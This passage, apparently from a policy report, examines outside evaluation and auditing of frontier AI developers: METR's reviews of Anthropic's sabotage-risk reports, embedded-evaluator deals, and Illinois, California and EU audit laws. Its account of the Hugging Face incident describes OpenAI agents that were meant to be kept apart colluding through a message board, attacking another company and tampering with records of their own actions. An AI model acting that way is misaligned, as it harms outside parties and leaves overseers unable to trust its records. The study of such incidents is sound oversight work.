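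An examiner on good terms with a company needs as much evidence as any other auditor to conclude that there is no fault. Three hundred trials without a failure are still consistent with a 1 per cent failure rate. If she accepts the company's test log without checking it, she is taking the company's word where another auditor would look for evidence. That may be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, but she should disclose it in her report.

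Honest staff also can't tell the examiner about faults they haven't found. An outsider may have planted documents in the training data, or careless training may have taught the model to underperform on tests, without the company knowing. If she knew the staff were honest, she could skip some checks on the company, such as whether someone has deleted log entries, but she would still need to search the data and train the model.

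## What happened when developers let outside evaluators in?

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of a report about two of its models and asked for a public review. Fifteen months later METR had six staff working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. No law required this, so the arrangements show how much access developers will give voluntarily and on what conditions.

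### Checking a company's own argument

In the draft, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the company shared. Besides the draft, METR saw a critique by one of the company's teams and samples from earlier tests, and Anthropic staff answered further questions in writing and on calls.

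METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including one about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and its reasoning is then a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to check, since a company with something to hide could have repeated its first answer.

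To guard against that, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review, and that person's account did not substantially conflict with the checklist. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

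METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant problems with the argument, down from six in an earlier version of the review. A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication, and METR says this led to no changes.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again provided the unredacted version (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May METR (2026) openly disagreed with the company, finding that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, and METR objected to the sample size and the way the questions were framed. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so at least one unfavourable review did not end the relationship.

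### A report that companies could leave

Early in 2026 METR also persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint assessment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

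The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR calls this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with developers affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and had little relevance to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. These choices were probably sensible for an organisation that wanted to be invited back, but they mean that readers cannot tell from the report which of the four companies was the least careful.

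Other agreements gave the developer more control. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR had access to the final model and its unedited reasoning. However, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Lawyers might reasonably check it for secrets, but communications staff normally review posts for other reasons.

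### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and the conditions under which they worked.

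OpenAI limited the period under investigation to 26 June to 13 July. The researchers had seven questions to answer about that period. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's internal investigation and planned repairs.

The researchers first spent two days on site at the end of July. After they questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back for two days to clear this up and run more experiments. When they pointed out that the data was still incomplete, OpenAI invited them for a third visit in mid-August and supplied a fuller set. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was part of an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

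By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned. If the three researchers had spent all six days on the transcripts alone, each would have had to read about 72 a day:

1,300 ÷ (3 × 6) ≈ 72

Each transcript was extremely long, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who complained that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

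The researchers still established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated through the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the exercise was scored more than to steal the answers. Some had also tampered with the records of their own actions, and the researchers found small instances of this in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

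They could not explain why many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July. They also could not judge whether OpenAI's repairs would work, because that was outside their scope. In July, METR had set a much higher standard for such investigations. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to determine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would reliably deal with the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

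OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

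The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an accident, and that this affected their drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. That free use seems less important than the concern about future invitations, which would apply to an evaluator with any source of funding.

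Meanwhile, METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organization sent one researcher for an exercise that ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site and kept its devices in the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

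OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal on their own authority that it had done so. Although they had seen more of the company than most outsiders ever had, they could disclose less of what they saw than in some shallower evaluations.

### Pledges in September, bargaining in October

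On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to hosting them. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI later added that assessors should have editorial independence, but that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

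On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". One of its four safety measures is review by outsiders, but the accord does not specify how to carry out the reviews.

That month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, asking for control over their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

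According to the same report, the two sides were still far from agreement. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

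Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not cover all of Anthropic's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not ask to approve the full text of reports. It redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made any major redactions.

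The accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the terms were changing and differed between evaluators. One source said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. But the fear of leaks is hard to resolve through negotiation. Someone familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that a fact a company regards as a trade secret may be the same fact an evaluator needs to judge a model's danger. For example, if the invented company's filter worked by an unusual method, its engineers would want to keep the method secret, but an auditor would need to describe it to explain why split requests got through.

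### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October, a day after METR published proposals for private staff interviews, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and access limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The third tier adds access close to that of an employee, and METR was the only evaluator in it.

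OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Goodfire studies models' internal calculations. The AI newsletter thezvi reproduces much of the companies' wording. The table lists the main terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic (third tier) | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Company laptops, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
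| SecureBio, at Anthropic (first tier) | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Models' abilities, their resistance to attack, and whether they behave as intended | Still under discussion in October | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for four months | OpenAI can withhold material on security, technical or commercial grounds; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
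| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Selected models, test results, safety documents and approved researchers, for six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
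| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal calculations during training | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. If Anthropic requires a redaction, METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as saying its report will also describe the limits of its access.

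The exclusions still matter because an evaluator who isn't allowed to see a model's architecture has to take the company's word on some questions, such as whether the model does a lot of its thinking in calculations that never appear in its written reasoning. METR's 2025 checklist included an assumption about this.

Faculty belongs to Accenture, a large consulting company, and Anthropic had named it in September as its first embedded evaluator. A commercial firm that hopes for further contracts is in a different position from a non-profit that does not charge for its assessments. Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar question about independence. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers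 improve their models, which makes it closer to a consultant than an auditor.

OpenAI presented its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its statement that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. The word "some" makes this narrower than Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says that none of the four firms can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

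OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That is partly fair, since these are first agreements and Transluce already hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. But a lack of standards does not explain why the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had described two months earlier. Anthropic had already published terms that came closer to that description.

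Another gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All four deal with models and the tools for testing and monitoring them. In the invented company, evaluators working on these terms might discover that split requests defeat the filter, but it wouldn't be their job to find out who had approved the release.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

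Apollo Research's terms set out how it may use conversations with OpenAI staff. OpenAI draws up a list of employees approved to speak with Apollo. Apollo can ask to speak to others, but if someone not on the list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI will not confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

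Suppose the invented company had the same agreement, and the tester who discovered the split requests wanted to tell the evaluators about them. She could speak to them privately only if she was on the list. The evaluators could then repeat her tests and publish the result as their own, since the fault lies in a model they can examine. The rule is much more restrictive when the evidence is only in people's memories. If she told them that a manager had dismissed the finding in a meeting, they would need the company's confirmation or a document to publish that. Without either, readers might learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

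There is a reasonable case for some rule of this kind, because an employee can be mistaken or have a grudge, and most careful investigators look for a second source. But the approved list tells the company who has been talking before the evaluators know what that person wanted to say. METR had asked for private interviews in October, and Anthropic had already let it contact volunteers and other employees privately during the 2025 review.

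Employees at OpenAI also had a recent reason to be cautious. According to the newsletter thezvi, the company had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, apparently for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The newsletter does not take a position on whether the dismissals were justified.

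The three researchers have publicly criticized the November agreements, which they say make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access during the week of the departure. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

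These accounts do not establish whether the three employees broke a reasonable rule. Any company may dismiss people who give away secrets, and one that works with outside evaluators needs clear limits on what staff can share. But even if OpenAI was within its rights, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after such a collaboration may tell the next evaluator less. The open letter's demand for protection from retaliation addresses this problem, but none of the terms OpenAI announced clearly provides that protection.

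### Can six people cover a laboratory?

METR's team may be too small to make full use of its access at Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They would have to read internal reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while designing their own tests, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic had compared METR's researchers to resident bank examiners, but Krell says that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

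He is right that six people cannot reach a sound conclusion about everything the company does. In the Hugging Face investigation, a single incident produced so much material that three people had to hand much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. But a small team can be useful if it chooses what to examine. The METR team might ask without warning for the records of three release decisions and follow each from the first test to the final approval. It would miss faults in the other decisions, but managers would not know in advance which three it would pick.

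John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, was much more enthusiastic in the same article and hoped other developers would follow Anthropic. Krell also welcomed the access, and mainly wanted more evaluators as the models become more capable.

METR could probably afford to send more people, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. METR describes both as external reviews, as it did the ones it wrote before it had staff inside the company. By late November its list of publications did not include a separate report by the embedded team, so it was too early to judge whether the access had led to findings that an outside reviewer would have missed.

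The same list includes two security incidents at METR in 2026, which illustrate why developers worry about giving outside evaluators access. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Who can end the access?

Developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators considerable access and independence. By the autumn of 2026, METR had desks at Anthropic and could publish criticism that the company could not veto. A regulator with legal powers might have needed years to obtain the same terms, and would have faced more legal resistance.

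But the company decided how much access evaluators got. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar pledges on the same day, yet two months later their evaluators had very different rights. When METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, OpenAI was free to offer it one training run instead, and METR could only accept or decline. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if no one says so, that they give something up for their privileged access.

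A company can also end the arrangement without breaking any promise. Apollo's assessment lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, so OpenAI only has to let them expire. None of the reported terms gives METR a right to remain at Anthropic. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest here, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Publicity offers some protection. Anthropic would find it embarrassing to remove METR's team after an unfavourable report, and METR could say publicly that it had lost access. OpenAI received much criticism for offering less than Altman had promised, but the evaluators still did not get Slack access or a free choice of employees to interview. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, companies would no longer decide what access evaluators get.

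## What do the laws now require?

As of late 2026, Illinois is the only American state with a law requiring frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and that requirement does not begin until January 2028. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide whether to have an outsider check. The European Union does not require a yearly audit either, but its regulator can demand access to a model to examine it and, since August 2026, can fine companies that refuse.

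| | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | California: SB 53; New York: RAISE Act | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same companies | Auditors, and developers that choose to hire them | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
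| What do outsiders examine? | Whether the company follows the Act and its own framework, and how well its internal controls work | Nothing, unless the company invites them | The controls a company needs to comply with state law | The provider's compliance, and the model itself |
| Whose criteria apply? | The state's, and the company's own | The state's, and the company's own | The state's | The EU's, with a voluntary code as one way to meet them |
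| What access does the law guarantee? | "All materials reasonably necessary" | None | None | Documents, information and, on request, the model |
| Who receives the result? | The company in full; the state and the public with redactions | The public gets the framework; the state gets incident reports | The company | The European Commission |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | California: $1 million per violation; New York: as in Illinois | Removal of the auditor from the register, and referral to the Attorney General | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
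| When does it start? | Audits in January 2028 | California: January 2026; New York: January 2027 | Register due by December 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from January 2029 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

### An annual auditor in Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

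The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company above both thresholds in the table to write, publish and follow a safety framework from January 2028. The computing total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, protects the weights from theft, and manages models that only its own staff use.

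The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

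On a plain reading, this definition leaves out much of the danger in the invented company's case. If a criminal gets attack code from the chatbot and launches the attack himself, a human is directing the cyberattack, and the Act treats expert help as catastrophic only for the listed weapons. The company could therefore write a framework without mentioning the filter. The definition would apply if the model carried out the attack as an unsupervised agent.

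Suppose the company covers the filter anyway and promises that no more than one split request in 100 will produce attack code, but then releases the model when one in 30 does. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. She must describe any material deviation, explain it and recommend how to prevent another. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. That assessment could reveal that a manager had overruled the testers.

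The audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and publication. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company hid an incident from the state. The auditor would look at incidents only because the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

The company may require the auditor to read its documents on site, forbid her to copy them or take notes, and bind her to confidentiality. It can do this only to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but those reasons would cover most of what she needs to read. A ban on notes would make it much harder to compare a log of 2,000 prompts with a release decision made months later.

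Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact that version too. The company must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The Act also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. An official who wanted to know how the filter failed might still have to go to court.

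A critical report can lead to a penalty only if the Attorney General sues, and nobody else can sue under the Act. A company that breaks its own framework has violated the law, so a finding that it did so gives the Attorney General initial evidence for a lawsuit. The penalties are small for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might save as much in fees as it risked in penalties. A second refusal could bring a penalty of up to $3 million, and either refusal would attract a lot of bad publicity.

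The Act does not tie the audit to a release, so the invented company, three weeks from launch, would not have to wait for its auditor. By launch, it would only have to publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. If the auditor reported ten months later, customers would have been using the leaky filter all that time.

Developers helped to shape the audit clause. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI. The amendments clarified who may audit, what an audit includes and how companies can protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028, which could help because auditors are in short supply. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois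 Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives auditors about a year and a half to build the expertise the law will need.

### Frameworks without auditors in California and New York

Illinois took most of its law from two earlier ones, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template in the three laws' definitions, thresholds and structure. All three require large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents, and each state's Attorney General enforces its law.

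California and New York do not require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows the framework, so officials have to learn of breaches in other ways. According to a 2025 announcement by California's governor, developers and the public can report possible incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects whistleblowers who disclose serious risks. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

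Officials may not learn much about near misses from these reports. Under the Illinois definition, a stolen model or a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, but some of them tampered with records of their actions. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the attack under the clause on deception, though its lawyers could have disputed that.

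Advocates also pushed for compulsory audits in the earlier laws, but MultiState reports that neither law includes them. Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* explains that New York instead requires a developer to state in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and its safeguards. The law does not specify who is qualified to do this work or what form it should take, and the developer need not share the results with officials. A developer therefore satisfies the law whether it hires a careful laboratory or a consultant who does only a superficial review.

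### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California began to regulate AI auditors through SB 813, which explicitly does not require developers to hire an independent verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in the state. Under the law, whose text GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a state agency decides which organisations receive a credential. Applicants must describe the tests and measurements they propose to use, and the agency can withdraw the credential for misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency on standards.

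The second law, AB 1405, applies to auditors whether or not they seek the credential. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law will have to register, meet standards of independence and give the client a signed report. Mondaq adds that the report must describe the limits of the audit, whether the client followed its internal safety standards, and how the client should fix any faults. The auditor must keep the report for ten years. The public can complain about an auditor through the register, but the law does not require the client to publish the auditor's findings.

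The main incentive to hire an auditor is a clause in SB 813 about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not specify which side the audit helps. Lawyers have read it as possible protection for developers, and it may prove to be. But if the invented company's auditor had warned it about split requests and it released the model anyway, a hospital that lost its computers could use the audit against the company. A cautious legal department might therefore decide that it was safer not to hire an auditor.

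On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria for credentialed auditors and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the register. The laws had allowed until January 2028 and January 2029, respectively.

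The order also told officials to recommend by 16 November 2026 whether the state should go further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals they had to consider:

- placing credentialed auditors inside frontier laboratories to carry out regular audits
- having developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified
- an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models, which an auditor would keep testing
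- adding losses of control, such as the Hugging Face attack, to the incidents that companies must report

The order did not impose any of these on developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. His support for the idea in 2026 was therefore a considerable change. The four outside advisers listed in *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) include Gillian Hadfield, who helped propose the comprehension audits described earlier, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

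Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, told MLex that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". She sees the California laws as the infrastructure for future audit requirements. That is plausible, since a state would struggle to require audits without a way to tell which auditors are competent. But California could also keep its register of auditors without ever requiring frontier developers to hire them.

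### Examination by the regulator in Europe

The EU AI Act tasks the European Commission, through its AI Office, with examining general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

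The Commission can start with an informal discussion or go straight to a request for information. In the request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and it can fine the provider for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission could ask the invented company for the test log and the record of who approved the release.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly when the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations. It can demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API) or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

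After the evaluation the Commission can require the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider for refusing access as well as for breaking the main duties. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum of:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

That is about 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois, ignoring exchange rates. The fixed €15 million matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million, since 3 per cent of €500 million is €15 million.

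The Commission may choose not to use these powers, so a European developer that responds cooperatively to the Commission's letters might never have an official test its model. Illinois, by contrast, will have every large developer audited each year, even when there is no suspicion of wrongdoing.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly fills the gap. The Commission published this voluntary code in 2025, and providers can sign it to show that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories agree to test each model that poses systemic risk and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. They also agree to send the AI Office a report on each of these models, along with anything the outside evaluators have written.

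A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it can show that the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few evaluators available, the second exception could apply fairly often, and a badly designed call would make it easier for a company to qualify.

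A provider can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show another way that it complies with the Act. The Code's outside tests are therefore neither fully voluntary nor strictly compulsory. The Act itself, unlike the Illinois law, does not require a developer to hire anyone.

### A federal audit, proposed but not passed

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would create a national audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The largest developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents.

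Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told lawmakers in mid-September 2026 that the company supported the bill's audit proposal. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. Two years earlier, NTIA had recorded that the company preferred voluntary commitments. OpenAI did not endorse the rest of the bill, which was still before Congress.

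OpenAI has commercial as well as safety reasons to want a national rule. It had called earlier that month for mandatory national safety requirements, and a company that answers to California, New York and Illinois would probably prefer a single authority. Its support can still be sincere, but given its commercial interests, the details it left out of its endorsement, such as who would choose the auditors and what they could see, may matter more to it than the principle.

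Illinois law already allows developers to comply by following certain federal rules instead. The state's emergency management agency is to list federal rules that are at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer that declares it will follow a listed rule will count as complying with the state Act to the extent that it follows that rule. The federal rule must require independent audits of how the company assesses catastrophic risk and reports incidents. The White House accord of September 2026 is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a weak audit clause, the agency would have to decide whether the clause was substantially equivalent to the state's.

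### Does a compulsory audit reach inside the model?

In Illinois, what an auditor can examine depends on what "materials" means. The Act entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need, but the only kind it names is the unredacted versions of published documents. It does not mention the model's weights, a version of the model without safeguards, or even an account for sending prompts.

An auditor could argue that she needs access to the model. The Act requires her to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which she would have little need for if she were only going to read policies. She also has to report whether the company followed its framework, and if the framework promises a certain failure rate, she can hardly confirm it without running tests. A developer could reply that the audit is about compliance, which she can determine from the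 developer's own test log. Nobody will know which reading prevails until the first audits take place or a court rules on one.

The gap is more definite for staff, who are not "materials", and the Act does not give the auditor a right to interview anyone. Its whistleblower clause protects safety staff who disclose a serious danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities, or to superiors and colleagues with the power to act, but it does not cover disclosures to the outside auditor. If the tester who found the split requests told the auditor that a manager had dismissed her concerns, the clause would not protect her, although it would if she reported the same thing to the Attorney General's hotline. Other employment laws might protect her, but she would need a lawyer to determine whether they apply.

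Without interviews or tests, an auditor would have less than Brundage and colleagues consider necessary even for limited assurance. Developers could offer much more, and some probably will, since they already voluntarily give outsiders more than this, but a reluctant developer could hand over only a well-kept set of documents and claim to have obeyed the law.

European officials have the stronger right, because the Act expressly allows them to demand access to the model by technical means beyond ordinary prompts, and a provider that refuses can be fined. It is less clear whether they could insist on the weights, because the Act mentions source code but otherwise requires only that the means be "appropriate". They would also need staff able to use such access.

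METR's team at Anthropic has broader access than any of these laws guarantees, but only with the company's consent. Similar arrangements would be required by law under the FRONTIER Act's provision for embedded evaluators and the onsite audits that California has been studying.

### Following a framework, or having a good one

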